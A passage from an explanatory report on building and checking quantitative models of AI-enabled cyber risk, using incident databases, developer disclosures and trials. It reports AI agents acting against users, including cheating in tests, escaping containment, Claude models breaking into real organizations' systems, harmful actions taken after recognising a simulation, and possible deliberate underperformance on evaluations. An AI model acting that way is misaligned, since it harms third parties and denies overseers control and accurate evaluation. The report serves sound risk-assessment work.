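| Threat-intelligence reports | Attempts per group, attackers' methods | Missing | The company noticed them and chose to publish | Yes, if they predate the panel |
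| Trials on practice networks | Access, spread | Number of runs | Evaluators chose the networks | If published |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures | Chance that an agent exceeds its limits | Several candidates | Searches of stored records, outside reports | Not if the panel met before July 2026 |

The last column is there to prevent counting evidence twice. If the experts had already used the ten trials to arrive at Beta(10, 20), adding the trials again would raise the chance of access from 0.33 to 0.40 and the yearly loss to $36 million. It is safest to update only with data that appeared after the experts answered.

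#### Databases and threat reports

The number of entries in a database may differ from the number of events. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, but it covers several cases at more than one company. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from a news article. A rise in entries could therefore reflect more press coverage rather than more harm.

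METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, took 18 of them from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those were in Anthropic's reports on its own models. Comparing developers by their number of cases would therefore mostly measure how much each one publishes. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, but such a case would be the least likely to reach the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents.

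Threat-intelligence reports describe attackers whom a company has caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show what is possible, but they omit people who used another model or escaped notice.

In an earlier case that Jackson and colleagues describe, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in one month. At that pace, one group would make about 204 attempts a year, compared with 10 in the extortion model. The expected loss would be $367 million a year if all 20 groups did the same, and about $35 million if only one did and the rest stayed at 10. The case is evidence about the upper end of the range for attempts, but it doesn't show how many groups will reach it, and it leaves out any attempts that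 failed. The ransom demands of up to $500,000 don't measure the loss either, because victims may not have paid.

#### Trials on practice networks

Trials at least have a known number of attempts. Jackson and colleagues consulted workshop participants, who welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks closer to real conditions than hacking puzzles. Results from these ranges can inform estimates of whether attackers get into a network and spread through it, but not of how many attackers there are or how much victims lose. Repeated runs on one network are also far from independent, since a single weak password could let the same AI system in every time. Running the system once on each of ten networks would therefore provide better evidence than running it ten times on one.

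#### OpenAI's disclosures

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. It chose not to publish one in which agents had reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, because the case was similar to those it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). A list that leaves out similar cases shows how many kinds of incident there are, but not how often they happen. The count also depends on whether the unit is cases or notified organizations. OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about misaligned agent activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

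Reporting delays can also make recent incident counts too low. Forlini reports that most of the 19 cases occurred in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. An analyst in October would therefore have seen few cases from August and September, whether or not OpenAI's new controls were working. The formula for unreported events can correct for this. If the company typically finds only a third of incidents within two months, the latest two months should count as less than one month of observation.

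A change in the rules can create a false trend in the other direction. In September, OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and introduced a process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Reports could rise even if incidents do not. European rules will fill only part of the gap, because the EU code's deadlines of five to 15 days start when the company becomes aware of a serious incident, and the reports go to authorities, not the public (The Next Web, in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

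#### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's figures are more useful because it searched its records systematically. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations after a mistake left supposedly sealed test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic later found that this search had missed some runs, including a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. It also built simulations of the situation and tested how often its models took harmful actions.

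| What the analyst divides by | Rate of harmful runs |
|---|---|
| All 481 million records | 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,006 test runs in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated reruns with Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Simulated reruns with Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |

These rates measure different things. A model of AI agents escaping control needs one node for how often an agent ends up with an open connection and a task it can't complete within the rules, and another for what the agent does in that situation. The reruns inform the second node. The searches' rate of 1 in 23,500 already combines both, so multiplying it by the chance of a faulty environment would count that chance twice. Even the rerun results should be discounted, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

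The incidents provide little evidence about criminals in the extortion model. One Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but that rate isn't comparable with the 0.20 chance of access, because the 200 attempts in the extortion model are attacks on chosen companies, not automated scans.

They do offer some evidence about detection. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the intrusion. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, these two cases raise the estimated chance that an intrusion goes unnoticed from 0.50 to 0.75, with a 95 percent range from 0.29 to 0.99.

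### Near misses

Events that stop short of disaster can inform the steps they passed through. Suppose an industry-wide shutdown can happen only after attackers take over a major supplier. Experts expect one takeover a year, with a prior of Gamma(5, 5), and give each a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a shutdown, with a prior of Beta(1, 9). Their estimate is therefore 0.1 shutdowns a year. Over the next three years, there are six takeovers and no shutdown:

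takeovers per year = (5 + 6) / (5 + 3) = 1.4

chance that a takeover leads to a shutdown = 1 / (10 + 6) = 0.06

The product is 0.086 shutdowns a year. An analyst who counted only the takeovers would have raised the estimate to 0.14. Near misses are evidence that trouble is common, which raises the estimate, and that something has been stopping it, which lowers the estimate. Which effect is larger depends on the two priors.

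In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model ended its attack once it identified its target as real. Luck may have been part of the reason, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that incident, it kept attacking in most of the runs. Counting the original run as one success for the model's restraint would therefore have been misleading. Investigators can replay an AI agent's decision hundreds of times, unlike an aircraft's near collision, so they can estimate a rate from a single near miss.

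However, Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented for AI. Workshop participants suggested NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, which collects reports through a third party because companies hesitated to share them with regulators.

### New systems and old data

By the time an analyst has enough data on one AI system, attackers may be using a newer one. A hierarchical model addresses this by treating each system's rate as a draw from a distribution of rates across systems. The analyst updates that distribution with data on older systems, then uses it as the prior for a new system's rate.

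In Anthropic's reruns, the three models' rates were about 80, 30 and 30 percent. Their mean is 47 percent, and they vary so much that the matching beta prior counts as only about two observations. Even if Anthropic had run each model a million times, the results would tell an analyst about as much about a fourth model as two runs of that model would. With only three models, the estimate of how much they vary is itself very rough, and the two with the lower rates are also the newer ones, which could be a trend.

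Another approach is to give old data less weight, for example by halving it each year. The experts' prior should be discounted in the same way. If its weight has halved since they answered, Beta(4, 16) becomes Beta(2, 8), and six successes in ten trials move the estimated chance of access to 0.40 instead of 0.33. But this method doesn't extrapolate trends. If success rates in yearly trials were 10, 30 and 60 percent, a weighted average of them could not exceed 60 percent, though next year's rate probably would.

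It is usually better to attach each result to the capability level of the system that produced it. A trial with a weak system then updates only the row for weak systems and doesn't lower the estimate for strong ones. The row for a new, stronger system starts with only the experts' prior. Results still go out of date eventually, because companies' defenses also change.

Workshop participants disagreed on how often to update a model, but they generally preferred to update after a major change, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, instead of only on fixed dates. This saves work but can bias the estimate upward if the analyst leaves out the time without incidents. Suppose the prior for the yearly rate of the industry-wide attack is Gamma(0.5, 5), and the first attack comes in the fourth year. The correct update includes all four years and gives 1.5/9 = 0.17 attacks a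 year. An analyst who starts counting in the year of the attack gets 1.5/6 = 0.25.

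## Checking the finished model and reporting its uncertainty

Once the tables are full and up to date, the analyst can calculate a total and should look for problems with it before anyone uses it. It makes sense to check first whether the model's numbers agree with one another, and then to compare the total with outside evidence.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

An expert's answers can break the rules of probability even if each looks reasonable alone. Suppose an expert says attackers have a 20 percent chance of gaining access and a 50 percent chance of spreading once they have it, but also says they spread in 15 percent of all attempts. The first two answers imply 10 percent, so at least one of the three is wrong. A short program can find such conflicts, along with table rows that don't add up to 1 and combined events rated more probable than one of their parts.

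Two kinds of evidence about one AI system should also lead to similar estimates. Murray and colleagues took AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and had their simulated experts estimate uplift separately from each score. The paired estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of test had little effect on the result, though both estimates could still be wrong.

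### Risk that falls as capability rises

If only the attackers get a better tool, their chance of success should not fall, but the total fell below the baseline in two of SaferAI's scenarios. The analyst should check for such drops at every node, because the total can rise even when some factors fall with AI assistance, if others rise enough. Murray and colleagues found this in three more scenarios.

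Because a fall isn't always a mistake, the analyst should ask for the reason and not simply rearrange the answers in rising order.

### Totals that clash with known losses

The baseline should fit the incident records after an allowance for unreported attacks. The extortion model predicts 12 successful attacks a year. Suppose the police recorded three last year. If victims report every successful attack, the model gives only a 0.2 percent chance of three or fewer reports, so the baseline is probably too high. If they report half, the chance is 15 percent, which is too high to justify changing the model. The comparison can't test the baseline if the model builder took the inputs from the same police records.

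A model's total may be lower than the recorded losses simply because the model covers less than the records do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect give lower limits on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A baseline for one kind of extortion therefore can't exceed the losses from all extortion, though it can be well below them.

### Reconciling the total with a direct estimate

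In an earlier example, an expert estimated the yearly loss at $30 million before seeing the diagram, then gave step estimates that imply $18 million. The analyst should first check that both figures cover the same year, the same victims and the same kind of average. If they do, the analyst should then work out how much each input would have to change, on its own, to close the gap.

| Input | Value in the model | Value needed for $30 million |
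|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 333 |
| Chance of access | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Chance of extortion | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Loss per success | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

The expert can probably rule out some of these at once, since few people would believe that every attack that spreads ends in a payment. Suppose the expert also realizes that the loss figure left out lawsuits, which add $0.5 million per success. Including them raises the model's total to $24 million. The expert then notices that the direct estimate included attacks on hospitals, which the model excludes, and lowers that estimate to $26 million. Someone else can check the reasons for both changes.

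The analyst may look for errors only in the less welcome figure. A developer who preferred $18 million could find several reasons to distrust the $30 million and never examine the steps behind the $18 million. To prevent this, the expert can look for reasons to change both estimates and write down each correction before anyone recalculates the total. The analyst should keep the original figures and report any gap that remains. Averaging the two estimates would do little harm if they were $24 million and $26 million, but would hide an unexplained disagreement if they were $5 million and $100 million.

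### Which range moves the total most

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records the effect on the total. In the table below, each input has two possible values, with probabilities chosen so that its mean equals the figure used so far. The inputs are independent.

The last column gives the value of information, which depends on a decision. Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs $12 million a year and halves the loss. It is worth requiring only if the expected loss is above $24 million, so the regulator would not require it at $18 million. Learning an input's true value is useful only if it could change the regulator's choice.

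| Input | Low value | High value (and its chance) | Yearly loss at each | Value of knowing the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 300 (50%) | $9 million, $27 million | $0.75 million |
| Access | 0.10 | 0.35 (40%) | $9 million, $31.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Spread | 0.40 | 0.60 (50%) | $14.4 million, $21.6 million | 0 |
| Extortion | 0.50 | 0.70 (50%) | $15 million, $21 million | 0 |
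| Loss per success | $1 million | $3.5 million (20%) | $12 million, $42 million | $1.8 million |

The loss per success affects the total most. If it is $3.5 million, the safeguard saves $21 million for $12 million, a gain of $9 million. There is a 20 percent chance of this, so learning the loss per success is worth $1.8 million a year. Knowing the chance of spreading is worth nothing by itself, since neither value would change the decision. Knowing the chances of both spreading and extortion is worth $0.15 million, because the expected loss is $25.2 million if both are high.

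Studies rarely settle a question completely. A trial on practice networks that identified the true chance of access four times in five would be worth only $0.3 million a year, a fifth of the value of certainty. A $0.3 million study of insurers' claims that settled the loss per success would be a much better use of money than a $1 million trial of access. Knowing the number of attempts would also be useful, but a study might not find it because criminals don't disclose failed attempts.

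The model multiplies these inputs, so a 10 percent change in any of them changes the total by 10 percent. They differ in importance only because the experts gave them ranges of different widths. An overconfident expert who gives too narrow a range can therefore make an important input look unimportant.

Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk would change if one factor became known. Their four main factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) all contributed about equally, so no single study would remove most of the uncertainty. Sensitivity analysis covers only what is in the model. Theirs leaves out the chance that evaluators underestimated an AI system's abilities, perhaps because the system deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this would matter more than any other parameter if they added it.

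### Shapley attribution

While sensitivity analysis concerns uncertainty, Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, divides a change in the total among the inputs that caused it. The analyst switches the inputs from their baseline values to their AI-assisted values one by one, records how much each switch adds to the total, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

SaferAI applies this to the logarithm of the risk. The order then makes no difference, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and each factor's share has a simple formula:

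share = ln(value with AI / baseline value) / sum of the absolute logarithms for all factors

Suppose AI raises the chance of access from 0.20 to 0.40 and attempts from 200 to 300, while the estimated loss per success drops from $1.5 million to $1.2 million and the model's other factors stay the same. The total expected loss rises from $18 million to $43.2 million. Dividing each factor's log change by the sum of the absolute log changes gives shares of 52 percent for access, 31 percent for attempts and −17 percent for the loss per success.

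Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the main cause of the change, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. Such results can help a developer decide where to look for safeguards, but they can't validate the estimates behind them. If an expert's range for the loss was too narrow, the −17 percent is wrong too, because the formula carries the error through. The shares also don't show the size of the change, since they can be the same whether risk rises by 1 percent or tenfold.

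Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of the factors stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking would show that the model is coherent, though not that it is accurate.

### One reviewer and three false estimates

SaferAI tested its review process by hiding three false estimates among twelve probabilities. A specialist reviewer objected to all three. This is weaker evidence for the process than it seems, because Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, and the objections were mild.

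| Step | Original | Altered | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining greater control of the system | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

If SaferAI had accepted the reviewer's 60 percent for the first step, the estimate would still have been a fifth higher than the original. A reviewer who calls every number a little high would catch many false ones, so it matters how often this reviewer objected to genuine estimates. The published log doesn't show that, because it covers only the altered steps.

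Three successes are also weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who notices only 37 percent of such errors would catch three out of three about one time in 20. A more informative test would use several reviewers and many scenarios, with both small and large errors.

### Tests against outcomes

None of these checks compares a prediction with what later happened. The closest practical test is to register a prediction before an uplift study reports its results. SaferAI plans to do this for studies of computer crime.

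A similar test in biology finished in 2026, though it tested forecasters rather than a risk model. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people who did not know the results of the 2025 laboratory trial to predict them. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and 27 percent of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent, while virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent.

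The forecasts of the success rates were clearly too high. At the forecast rate of 27 percent, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded, but only four did. The two median forecasts also imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25. The trial does not rule this out, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial would need about 640 participants, instead of 153, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

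After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the trial's results would have tested only one step in the chain. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

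A backtest checks the model against past losses instead. For the extortion model, the analyst could use only data from before 2024 as inputs, predict the losses for 2024 and 2025, and compare the predictions with the recorded losses. A model that predicts very wide ranges would pass easily, so the analyst should also compare its accuracy with that of a simple forecast, such as no change from 2023. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources disagree so much about damage that backtesting is hard even where records exist.

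Some predicted changes should be large enough to detect even with poor data. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts many more attacks per criminal group once AI systems can complete all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If criminals had access to such systems and attacks per group did not increase, that would count against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI capabilities and attacks are both changing quickly. To help separate cause from coincidence, Murray and colleagues advise recording the best open and closed AI models at each date.

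### Whether a single probability claims too much

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to expressing the answer as a probability. He argues that probabilities suit randomness, such as the roll of a die, but that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. Andrew Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and contributed to the *Open Problems* paper, proposes two other measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

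Suppose investigators know that 30 of 200 extortion attempts gained access and 130 failed, but can't establish what happened in the other 40. The Belief in access is 30/200, or 0.15. The Plausibility is 70/200, or 0.35, because all 40 unknown attempts might have succeeded. The probability based on the known cases alone is 30/160, or 0.19, but a reader given only that figure couldn't tell that a fifth of the outcomes are unknown.

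Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25 percent may have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.25, or almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

These measures have their own difficulties. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will occur. If each expert leaves the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief is 0.32. If they put the rest of their confidence in there being no catastrophe, it is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that no formula is always best and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. He also thinks that probability often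 suits computer intrusions, which are common enough for their frequency to be measured.

Interval probabilities are a simpler alternative. The expert gives a lower and an upper limit for each step, without saying which values between them are more likely. With 0.15 to 0.35 for access, 0.40 to 0.60 for spreading and 0.50 to 0.70 for extortion, the model gives 6 to 29 successes a year and a loss of $9 million to $44 million. The range is wide because it allows for all the steps being at their lower limits together, or all at their upper limits. That is reasonable if nobody knows how the steps are related, but a regulator with a $28 million limit can't tell from this range whether the loss would exceed it. Murray and colleagues also note that calculations with intervals can be demanding in large models.

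Murray and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) in which assessors place likelihood in bands that span orders of magnitude and combine it with severity in a ten-level matrix. Broad bands avoid false precision and make it feasible to assess many risks. But a band from $10 million to $100 million would contain both the $18 million baseline and the $40.5 million estimate with AI, so it would not show the more than twofold increase.

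### Matching the answer to the decision

The main reply to these objections is that decisions need comparable numbers. A regulator who declines to require the $12 million safeguard is acting as if the expected loss were below $24 million, even if no one has written down an estimate. Numbers also let people compare AI with other dangers. US aviation guidance, for example, requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. And a prediction that losses will rise tenfold is easier to refute than a prediction that they will rise "significantly".

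This reply justifies using numbers, but not always a single number. If an interval lies entirely below $24 million, the regulator can reject the safeguard without knowing more. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can be good enough for one use and inadequate for another. Setting a limit may call for cautious upper estimates, while choosing between safeguards may need only lower bounds or a rough direction.

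| Use | Answer that may be enough |
|---|---|
| Sorting a long list of risks for further study | Bands |
| Choosing which safeguard to build first | A ranking that holds across several models |
| Choosing which study to fund | A range for each input, and the decision it could change |
| Enforcing a limit on risk | An upper estimate, or the chance of exceeding the limit |
| Weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefit | An expected loss, with its range |
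| Explaining how much anyone knows | Belief and Plausibility |

Reporting only the extortion model's mean of $18 million a year would leave out most of what a regulator needs. With the two-value inputs from the sensitivity table, the median is much lower, at about $10 million. The expected loss has a 25 percent chance of exceeding $24 million, the point at which the safeguard pays for itself, and a 3 percent chance of exceeding $100 million. The report should add that these figures cover only uncertainty about the inputs, and leave out variation from year to year and any route to extortion missing from the diagram.
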